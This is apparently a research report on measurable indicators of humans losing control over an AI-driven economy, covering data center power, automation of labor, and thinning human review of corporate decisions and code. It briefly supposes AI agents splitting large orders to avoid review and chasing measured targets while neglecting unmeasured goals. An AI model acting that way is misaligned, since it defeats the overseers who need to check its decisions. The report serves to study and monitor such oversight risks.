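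At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied. When they know the number and type of chips at a site, they can make a more reliable estimate than cooling equipment allows by multiplying the number of chips by the server power needed per chip.

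About 80 percent of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

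Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest sites in November 2026:

| Site | Estimated IT power | Range within a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 740 to 1,450 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 680 to 1,320 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 590 to 1,150 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. They also show the sites' capacity, which may be much higher than their actual use. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the IEA's estimate that the world's data centers have a capacity of 120 GW. At full power all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, more than twice their actual use in 2025.

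Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing, though the share could be from 30 to 78 percent. The 99 sites in the database have 15.7 GW of IT power, or roughly 19 to 24 GW with cooling and other equipment. The IEA's satellite tracking found about 17 GW at 93 AI sites in September 2026. The two lists differ, but their similar totals are reassuring.

Satellite images are most useful for spotting data centers before they start operating. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A researcher who spots the land clearing might have more than a year's warning before the electricity use appears in any statistics. The 93 sites that the IEA tracks should have about 50 GW of capacity once they are complete, nearly three times what they had in September.

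### The queue in Texas

Developers have to ask a grid operator for a connection before their data centers can use its power. These requests can arrive even before the land is cleared, so they look like an ideal leading indicator. In Texas, data centers and other large users have asked to connect about 474 GW, almost four times the capacity of all the world's data centers.

Most of the capacity in the Texas queue will not be built any time soon. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to add 120 GW by 2030. Even if developers built all of that in Texas, about three-quarters of the queue would remain unbuilt. The IEA reports that the capacity of planned data centers also far exceeds peak electricity demand in Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, and says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

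A developer who wants one data center can apply for power in several places and build wherever it is available first. Developers also request more power than they initially need, then install servers gradually. Suppose a developer requests 1 GW in each of four places and builds one site, where the servers will need 700 MW when all are running. If half are running after a year, the site uses 350 MW, less than a tenth of the 4 GW the developer requested.

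Applying to connect to the grid is also cheap. A 2025 Texas law requires large applicants to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, so the fee is unlikely to deter many speculators. A much higher fee could shrink the queue without changing what anyone builds.

It would be better to count only projects whose developers have ordered transformers or started clearing land. This would give less warning, but a rise in the count would be much stronger evidence that energy use will grow.

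### More work from the same electricity

AI could take on far more work without using much more electricity. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people had asked AI for the same mix of tasks in 2025 as in 2024, a 50 percent rise in electricity use could have covered 15 times as many tasks. But the mix has changed, and agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. The growth in tasks therefore can't be worked out from electricity use alone.

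Better chips have a smaller but steadier effect. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing per unit of power at the record sites is therefore growing by about 40 percent a year. Tracking only electricity will underestimate how fast AI is growing, so it makes sense to track computing capacity as well.

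### Private power plants and sites abroad

Utility data leave out electricity that data centers generate themselves. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centers with around 15 to 27 GW by 2030. Running at full output all year, these plants would generate 131 to 237 TWh, or 14 to 25 percent of data centers' projected electricity use. The actual amount would probably be lower, because a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centers use.

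Plans for gas plants are as unreliable an indicator as grid queues. TRT Haber reports that by August 2026 developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to US data centers. Satellite images reviewed for an earlier IEA report showed land clearing or construction at only about one-fifth of on-site gas projects. A regulator could track the projects being built through gas deliveries and air-quality permits, but would have to check them often. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, so a company could build an entire site between two annual surveys.

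On-site power also weakens outside control. A grid operator can shut down a data center that depends on the grid but not one with its own power plant, although a gas supplier might be able to. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest proposed sites would be fully off-grid. The share of capacity that no grid operator could switch off is worth tracking separately because it reflects outside control as well as size.

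National figures can also miss computing that companies move abroad. North America accounted for 80 percent of the power in proposals for giant data centers in 2025, but only 64 percent in the first half of 2026. The share outside North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from about 6 to 15 percent. These are proposals, so much of this shift may never happen. If it does, a US retailer could run its AI purchasing agents in Malaysia without adding to US electricity use. Only worldwide data would include the electricity those agents use, and Epoch AI's coverage is still mostly American.

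### Why robots would show up late

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Companies installed 542,000 of them that year, more than half in China. These figures don't include the robots' electricity use, which researchers have to estimate.

A robot that draws 1 kilowatt, a round number used for illustration, uses 8.76 megawatt-hours if it runs all year. At that rate, all 4.66 million robots would use about 41 TWh, and matching data centers' use in 2025 would take about 55 million robots, nearly 12 times as many. The UR5e, a small robot arm that works alongside people, typically uses about 200 watts, according to its manufacturer. Matching the data centers would take about 277 million robots like that. Large welding robots use more, but they stand idle for part of the day.

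National electricity totals would reveal a robot boom very late. If companies installed twice as many robots next year, the extra 542,000 robots would use less than 5 TWh a year, or about 0.015 percent of the world's electricity. That increase would be too small to notice in electricity data, but the doubling would be obvious in shipment data. National generation is more useful for testing whether the whole economy has started to grow faster.

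Robot shipments are also an imperfect indicator. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program, so Gondauri and Batiashvili don't treat them as fully autonomous agents. Shipment counts can rise because carmakers are opening new plants, and they leave out drones and self-driving trucks. The federation publishes its annual figures only about nine months after the year ends. Customs offices record robot exports every month, but they miss robots that a country both makes and uses. It would help to know who the buyers are, because a growing share going to robot makers, mines and chip factories would be closer to what Critch describes than a boom in car factories.

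Hourly meter readings could show changes in when individual factories operate. Suppose a factory uses 1 MW during the 80 hours a week when people work there, and 0.2 MW the rest of the time. If robots kept it running at full power day and night, its weekly use would rise from about 98 to 168 megawatt-hours, with most of the increase at night and on weekends. Steelworks and glassworks already run all night with people on shift, so an investigator should compare the readings with staff rosters. A factory that used full power all night with nobody on the roster would be worth a visit, though its owner might still be monitoring it from home.

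### How the indicator scores

| | Data-center electricity use | Site capacity from satellite images | Requests to connect to a grid | Robot shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | On growth, but not on the total | Roughly, if they identify the same equipment | Yes, for one grid | Mostly, if they define robots the same way |
| Who holds the data? | Utilities and operators, while the public gets estimates | Anyone who can buy the images | Grid operators | Robot makers and their industry association |
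| How late does it arrive? | Months after the year ends | Days to weeks after a satellite passes | Whenever the grid operator publishes it | About nine months after the year ends |
| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Only at great expense | Only at great expense | Cheaply, by applying in several places | Not cheaply, since several makers would have to falsify sales |
| Does it rise only when control falls? | No, it also rises when people make more videos | No, people may closely supervise the work | No, it also rises with speculation | No, most robots repeat a fixed program |

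Of the indicators that are hard to fake, satellite images give the earliest warning, but they show only growth in computing. A regulator could learn more by requiring every large data center to report its electricity use each month, including any electricity it generates itself, and the names of customers who rent its computing. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year, so it could start by also asking for customers' names.

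## Testing whether production still depends on human labor

A factory that runs all night with no staff no longer depends on workers, at least on site. If most of the economy worked that way, people would lose two kinds of influence. Workers can slow or stop production by refusing to work, which gives them some say even in firms whose owners would rather ignore them. They also see what their firms do, so a warehouse clerk may notice that her company has started stockpiling explosives long before a regulator asks.

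Human owners could still control an automated economy, so falling dependence on human labor shows only that one source of human influence is shrinking.

Labor's share of income is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. A port can't load a ship without its crane operators, even if they earn only 1 percent of its revenue.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether computing and AI are about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He concluded that this was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents a tracker that keeps three of the tests and updates its results monthly:

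| Nordhaus's test | Does Stanford use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | No, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes |
| The capital stock is growing faster than output | No, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes |
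| Productivity growth that official accounts miss is rising | No, because the official accounts don't contain it |

Dropping the first test is understandable but costly, because the capital share is hard to interpret without it. Economists describe how easily capital replaces labor with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

*capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (capital ÷ labor)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)*

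Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, and the amount of capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.25, capital's share rises to 51 percent. If σ is 1, the share stays at 40 percent, and if σ is 0.8, it falls to 27 percent. In the last case, labor's share rises because the added machines can't easily replace the work people do.

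Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. Better machines added little to growth until they took over more tasks. Labor's share of income could therefore stay fairly steady for years while AI takes over one task after another, then fall quickly once AI can do the last few.

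### How Stanford scores twelve series

Stanford launched its tracker as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It follows twelve US data series, including some that Nordhaus didn't propose. One is the real interest rate, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they would then see less reason to save. The scoring has five steps:

1. Arrange each series so that a rise points toward growth driven by automation. Convert shares to logits, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), which have no upper or lower limit.
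2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and model how long departures from the trend tend to last.
3. Use this model to simulate many alternative histories, and fit a new trend to each. This allows for uncertainty about the original trend.
4. For each new trend, simulate values after 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and stayed at that year's level.
5. Compare the real series, averaged over a year, with the simulated values, averaged in the same way.

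A series at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A series at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and the 80th is neutral.

The fourth step gives high scores to series that were already rising. If a series has always risen by half a point a year, and its simulated values have a standard deviation of 3 points around the 2010 level, the 95th percentile is about 4.9 points above that level. The series passes that percentile in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and is 8 points above the 2010 level by 2026. It scores as strong evidence even though its rate of increase has not changed.

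The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this deliberately because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence too. That is reasonable for a history of automation, since automation has been under way for a long time. Someone who wants a warning needs to know whether anything has changed recently, so it would help to publish a second score comparing each series with its earlier trend extended to the present. The series in the example would then score as neutral.

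### What the tracker shows

The tracker's update of July 1, 2026 gives these results. The last column shows how many series would get each score by chance if nothing had changed since 2010:

| Score | Series | Number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of fixed assets | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and other information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation | 4 | 1.8 |
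| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy consumption; two measures of capital's share through the supply chain | 6 | 7.2 |
| Contradictory | None | 0 | 2.4 |

In a June copy of its tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two series as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral, and reported "no decisive evidence of takeoff". By July it had changed only one rating, moving real interest rates from neutral to mild. Its comment on them stayed the same, so they may have only just crossed the threshold for mild.

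In July, six of the twelve series were at mild or above, compared with the 2.4 expected by chance. If the series were independent, six or more would reach that level only about 2 percent of the time, but they aren't independent. For example, a boom in data center construction raises both electricity generation and spending on computers. If the twelve series were six pairs that always moved together, the probability of six or more reaching that level would be about 10 percent.

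The two strong series also deserve less weight because Stanford describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. Without them, four of the remaining ten series are at the mild level, compared with the two expected by chance. If the ten series were independent, four or more would be at that level by chance about one time in eight.

The highest-scoring series mostly concern what companies are buying and building. Output and productivity growth remain neutral. One would expect this pattern if companies were investing heavily in AI but still needed people to produce things.

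### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Capital's share of income covers the whole economy, including houses and oil wells, so it can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Stanford also looks for particular industries that are losing their dependence on labor. The network-adjusted private capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a good that ends up paying for capital rather than labor, counted through the whole supply chain. For each industry,

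*network-adjusted share = own payments to capital + sum of (spending on each supplier × that supplier's network-adjusted share)*

with all payments measured per dollar of sales.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, which make machines and metal. The machine makers buy metal, and the metal makers buy spare parts:

| Per dollar of sales | Machines | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from the other industry | 30 cents | 20 cents |
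| Paid to labor | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Paid to capital | 30 cents | 60 cents |

Each industry's share depends on the other's, so an analyst has to solve for both at once:

*machines = 0.30 + 0.30 × metal*

*metal = 0.60 + 0.20 × machines*

The network-adjusted capital share is 51 percent for machines and 70 percent for metal. If the machine makers replace all their workers and pay the 40 cents to capital instead, their own payroll falls to zero. But their network-adjusted share rises only to 94 percent, because about 6 cents of each dollar still reaches workers in the metal industry. Those workers could still halt machine production by going on strike.

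The share can reach 100 percent only if the industry and all its direct and indirect suppliers pay nothing for labor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes this as a full self-replication loop, in which machines can make more machines without human labor.

A high share in a single industry can overstate how close it is to such a loop. National accounts treat the purchase of a factory robot as investment, not as an everyday cost. A solar farm could therefore pay almost nothing to labor, directly or through its everyday purchases, even though people built all of its panels. To confirm a loop, an analyst would have to check that the share is also close to 100 percent in the industries that make the equipment. Imports can also distort the share, because a company that moves jobs to a supplier abroad may appear to have automated them.

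Stanford tracks the share for electronics, which is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry, which is flat and below its peak earlier this century. These two series come closest to testing for production without people, and neither shows any sign of it.

### How fast a loop without workers could grow

Today, building twice as many factories would achieve little, because there would be no workers for the new ones. If machines could do all the work, growth would be limited by how fast the economy could make more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, even with no new technology beyond the AI and robots needed to replace workers. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, bases the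 calculation on US data for 398 sectors, including what each one buys from the others and how much equipment it needs.

For an economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate is

*growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output*

If each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement equipment, 40 cents is left for expansion. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 80 cents of capital, the growth rate is 0.5 per year, and output doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder solves the same problem for all sectors together and finds the mix that can grow fastest.

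These are the doubling times in years from the technical series, with each row adding to the one above:

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Costs of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Higher costs for mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 |
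| People consuming about half of what the economy could reinvest | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even if AI could do every job, today's economy couldn't grow this fast because it produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is about 1 percent of output now, but would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Those first few years would be the best time for a warning, and a rapid rise in machinery's share of output might provide one.

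Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar result in two simpler ways. First, US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They reduce this to a year or less, mainly because AI could run the factories better. Second, they assume a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They raise this estimate to between one and two years because building new factories quickly would cost more, then lower it to about one year to account for savings on human labor.

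The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. They also call their work rough, and once give the likely doubling time as "a few years" instead of about one year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. If robots became cheaper as more were built, later doublings would be faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

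### Consumption, chips and construction

People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces today. If human owners stayed in charge, they might prefer to keep consuming most of it, which would slow growth. Binder replies that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest. If two equal economies could both grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. This argument is a good reason to expect high investment, but it assumes that people can't agree to slow down. Consumption's share of output is therefore worth tracking. If it kept falling while output grew very quickly, the economy would be starting to look like Critch's production web, which builds more and more for itself.

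Chips are a harder problem than Binder's article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. In his technical tables, the doubling time with factories running around the clock lengthens from 0.9 to 1.5 years when robots and computing become ten times as expensive. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but seven extra months could matter a lot to a government trying to respond. The calculation also assumes that chipmakers have the same capital needs as the rest of the electronics industry. Advanced chip factories take years to build and rely on equipment that few companies can make, so money might not be enough to speed them up.

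Construction delays would still allow rapid growth. If each dollar of building work took an average of two years to become useful and equipment arrived instantly, the doubling time would still be only 1.4 years. This average delay is shorter than the full construction time because some materials arrive near the end. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets a separate delay for each sector and gets a growth rate of 0.68 per year, close to the 0.63 it gets by using one delay for buildings and another for everything else.

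All of these estimates extend economic relationships far beyond observed conditions. Partly for this reason, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. It defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. The slowest result in Binder's table, a doubling time of three years, falls below that threshold at about 26 percent a year. Full automation is also a very demanding assumption, since Binder himself says current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can do.

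Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce labor's share of income, whereas automating research alone might not. It therefore makes sense to track physical work separately from office work, since AI could write most of the world's software while people still did nearly all the mining, construction and repairs.

### Why human work might increase first

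Employment could rise while companies were building the machines to replace workers. Binder thinks investors would compete for construction workers and machinery, and that more people might work in factories during the boom. In Forethought's scenario, people also do the physical work at first, but AI systems direct them through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Production would still depend entirely on human labor, so workers would keep the power to strike. But they might not understand what they were building, and would know much less about what the firm was doing.

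Wages can also be misleading. If output grew tenfold while labor's share fell from 60 to 12 percent, total pay would double. Few workers would have an obvious reason to complain, but the economy would depend on them far less.

Payroll data can at least show quickly which jobs are disappearing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 US firms, with 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Since then, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed, leaving a gap of about 18 percent by April 2026. Among workers of all ages, employment rose by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed jobs and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

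Employment among young people fared worse in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern in those where users tend to work alongside it. This begins to distinguish AI that replaces people from AI that helps them, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Stanford cites one study that attributes similar declines in junior hiring to remote work, and another that found the same age pattern in Denmark whether or not firms encouraged workers to use AI.

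Even if AI caused the decline, the firms still need their older workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022, so losing many of them would barely affect how much production depends on people.

### Scores on the five questions

| | Capital's share of income | Network-adjusted capital share | Employment in AI-exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | Mostly, though they may divide self-employed people's income differently | Only if they use the same tables and treat imports the same way | On the number of jobs, but not always on which ones are exposed |
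| Who holds the data? | National statistical offices | National statistical offices | Payroll companies and tax offices |
| How late does it arrive? | Months | A year or more, and much longer for detailed tables | Weeks |
| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Not cheaply for a whole country, though owners can report their pay as profit | Cheaply for one firm, by moving workers to a supplier abroad | Cheaply for one firm, by changing job titles |
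| Does it rise only when control falls? | No, it also rises with rents and profits | No, human owners may still be in charge | No, and it can rise or fall while control is slipping |

The network-adjusted share best measures whether production still depends on human labor, but the data arrive too slowly. The US government collects the data for its most detailed supply-chain tables every five years, and the latest set covers 2017. Even yearly tables would be badly out of date if an automated sector doubled in size every year. Fifteen months after the period they described, the sector would be 2.4 times as large.

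A government could get a quicker answer by asking power companies, ports and food producers how long they could keep operating if nobody came to work. It could then compare their answers with what happened during strikes, storms and public holidays. If a port that used to stop within an hour without its workers can now run for a month without them, they have lost most of their leverage, no matter what share of its revenue they earn.

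## Measuring how long and how carefully humans review major corporate decisions

This indicator tracks how long people spend on major corporate decisions before approving them, and how often they catch problems. People still have a good deal of control over a port that can run for a month without its workers if its directors read every large contract and know why the company is signing it.

Review time is easier to measure than care, and in extreme cases it is enough to show that a review wasn't careful. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how software at Cigna, a US health insurer, flagged treatments that didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.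 Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a way to pay doctors faster.

Many of those refusals may have been correct under Cigna's rules, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. This is rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves a decision without examining it enough to catch errors. Cigna's software only compared codes, so rubber-stamping doesn't require advanced AI.

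### What a company would have to record

A company first has to define a major decision. The definition might cover any decision that commits more than 1 percent of yearly revenue or would take over a year to undo, and any change to what AI agents may do without asking. It should count related purchases as one decision, so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting a large order. The data should also include decisions that nobody reviewed, with a review time of zero.

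For each decision, the company would log when the proposal arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when they approve or reject it. The time between arrival and opening is only waiting. The time between opening and the decision may include breaks, so it makes sense to count only the minutes in which the reviewer scrolls, types or opens attachments. This would still miss review work done outside the document, such as a phone call to the supplier.

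Automated activity can distort review records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that bots made about 38 percent of the entries in one software company's records. A bot that responds within seconds can make it look as if a proposal found a reviewer immediately, so the researchers began timing at the first response from a person other than the proposal's author.

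The company should weight review times by what is at stake. Suppose reviewers spend an hour on each of nine $1 million contracts and five minutes on a $91 million acquisition. The simple average is 54.5 minutes per decision, which sounds careful, but the average weighted by value is about 10 minutes.

Averages also hide how unevenly people spread their attention. A team that spends 30 minutes on each of 60 decisions has the same average as a team that spends ten hours on each of three and ignores the other 57. The median is 30 minutes for the first team and zero for the second, so a company should report the median and the share of decisions that got less than a minute, as well as the average.

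### When decisions multiply faster than reviewers

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a week for major decisions, or 1,800 minutes in total. With 60 decisions a week, each can get 30 minutes. If AI agents then double the number of decisions every four months and the company hires no more reviewers, the time available shrinks quickly:

| Months | Decisions a week | Minutes for each | Share that could still get 30 minutes |
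|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 120 | 15 | 50% |
| 8 | 240 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 12 | 480 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 16 | 960 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,920 | 0.9 | 3% |

After 20 months, each decision gets about 56 seconds. Hiring four times as many reviewers would buy the company only eight months.

The last two columns describe different responses to the same shortage. Reviewers can look at every decision briefly, or examine a few properly and approve the rest without review. The average time per decision would be the same, so an outsider needs to know both how many decisions people review and how long they spend on each of those.

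The example assumes a fast doubling time of four months. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes roughly tripled in a little over a year, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the reviewers in the example would still have about five minutes per decision after 20 months.

The calculation also assumes that the new decisions matter as much as the old ones. A company with the same budget that makes 32 times as many decisions is mostly making smaller ones, which may need less review. Reporting review minutes per million dollars committed would help. If that figure held steady while minutes per decision fell, the company might only have divided its work into smaller pieces.

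### Review at a company that doubled its output

Nobody publishes review times for corporate boards, so the best evidence comes from software, where companies routinely log who reviewed what. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues usually check before it becomes part of the product. Most pull requests are far less important than an acquisition, but they show what people do when they suddenly have much more to check.

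In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and merged pull requests per engineer, the measure the company had targeted, had risen 2.31-fold.

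The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. This is how review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total more than tripled and the unreviewed share nearly tripled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without commenting.

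Overall waiting times fell because more changes skipped careful review, so it would have been wrong to conclude from them that reviewers had caught up. For the slowest tenth of pull requests, the time from first draft to completion peaked at 66 hours or more in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

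The effect on quality is less clear. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out slower damage, because their data don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its output probably rose more than most companies' would.

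### Review of open-source code

Review records for open-source software are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared projects from 224 organizations in early 2024 and again from late 2025 to mid-2026. In both periods, another person reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally.

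Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter got much less attention. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and less than 30 percent later. Some of the drop came from a shift in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, people typically reviewed about 40 percent in the later period.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and 46 percent for the others. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before across more code. This would match what He and colleagues found. AI may also write longer code for the same job, which would lower comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

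In the open-source projects sampled in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Among AI-assisted changes, those from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, while the opposite was true of code people wrote without AI.

These studies cover different projects and detect AI use in different ways, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a trend. Comparisons of review rates across companies could mislead for similar reasons. In a project with one maintainer, a lack of outside review may only mean that there was nobody else to ask.

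### Why checking may stay expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, offers a theory of why review thins out. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result:

*cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience*

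The first cost falls as computing power grows. The second depends on experts, who take years to train and whose wages may rise as they become scarcer. It also depends on how long mistakes take to appear, which can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment.

Suppose a contract costs $500 to draft and $300 for a lawyer to check. Skipping the check saves 38 percent of the total. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $5, skipping the check saves 98 percent. The lawyer's speed and fee haven't changed, but a company that skips the check can now produce contracts for about a sixtieth of what a competitor that keeps it spends.

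The paper defines a "measurability gap" for the whole economy:

*measurability gap = share of tasks AI can do more cheaply than people − share of tasks whose results people can afford to check*

This difference can be zero even when many tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The paper calls these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". If AI can do 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 60 percent, the difference is zero, but these may not be the same tasks, and up to 40 percent of all tasks could be in the zone. Researchers should estimate that share directly.

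Companies still have a reason to use AI in this zone if someone else bears the consequences of its failures. The AI agents pursue whatever the company measures, such as sales or the number of contracts signed, and may neglect things the company wants but doesn't measure. Sales and GDP can then rise while people know less and less about what they are getting. He et al. describe a mild case in which a company's target, merged pull requests, reflected the increase in output but not the decline in human review.

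The theory implies that legal liability would help, because a company that has to pay for its agents' mistakes has more reason to check their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu also describe a feedback loop they call the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections to AI's work become data that can train it to do more of the experts' job. They treat this as a threat to human expertise, but the same corrections could also train AI to check work.

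### Can AI do the checking?

AI systems may share blind spots, so *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls it a false comfort to think AI could do most of the checking. If it could, the cost to verify would fall along with the cost to automate, and less human review would often be harmless. But suppose an AI reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 errors. A second reviewer that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would leave about 10, while a copy of the first might leave all 100.

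The paper's conclusions also depend partly on its definitions. It counts a check as part of execution once the check can be measured reliably, as when software has to pass an automated test, so the cost to verify covers only the remaining checks. By this definition, AI can never take over verification, however much checking it does. It would be more useful to know how much checking remains, but the paper doesn't measure that.

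AI has already taken over much of code review in software. Automated reviews reached 84 percent of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, with no sudden drop in quality. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82 percent of 2,590 survey respondents had used AI to review code. Between 39 and 46 percent had used it to produce comments with a person involved, and 13 to 23 percent had let it do so autonomously. But 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, so some of the human work has moved from checking code to checking the AI's comments.

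The assumption that AI can't do much of the checking therefore looks too strong for code. It is more plausible for decisions such as buying a rival or closing a factory, which can't be tested first and whose outcome may not be clear for years. Even for these, AI can check figures and find missing clauses, which leaves people more time for the rest.

A company could test whether human review improves accuracy by giving the same 200 proposals with known errors to people alone, an AI reviewer alone, and both together. The most informative result would be the number of errors that people catch but the AI misses. If there are hardly any, human review adds little to accuracy.

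Good automated checking can narrow the oversight gap, but it doesn't put people in charge of the company's decisions. Even if an AI reviewer stopped every faulty contract, the directors might not know what the company was buying or why.

### Fast approvals and slow ones

A purchasing manager who approves a contract renewal in one minute may be delegating sensibly if she knows the supplier well and a lawyer has read the terms. If the contract is also small and easy to cancel, reading it again would waste her time. A log that leaves out the lawyer's time would make her approval look careless, so a company should add up the time of everyone who worked on the review.

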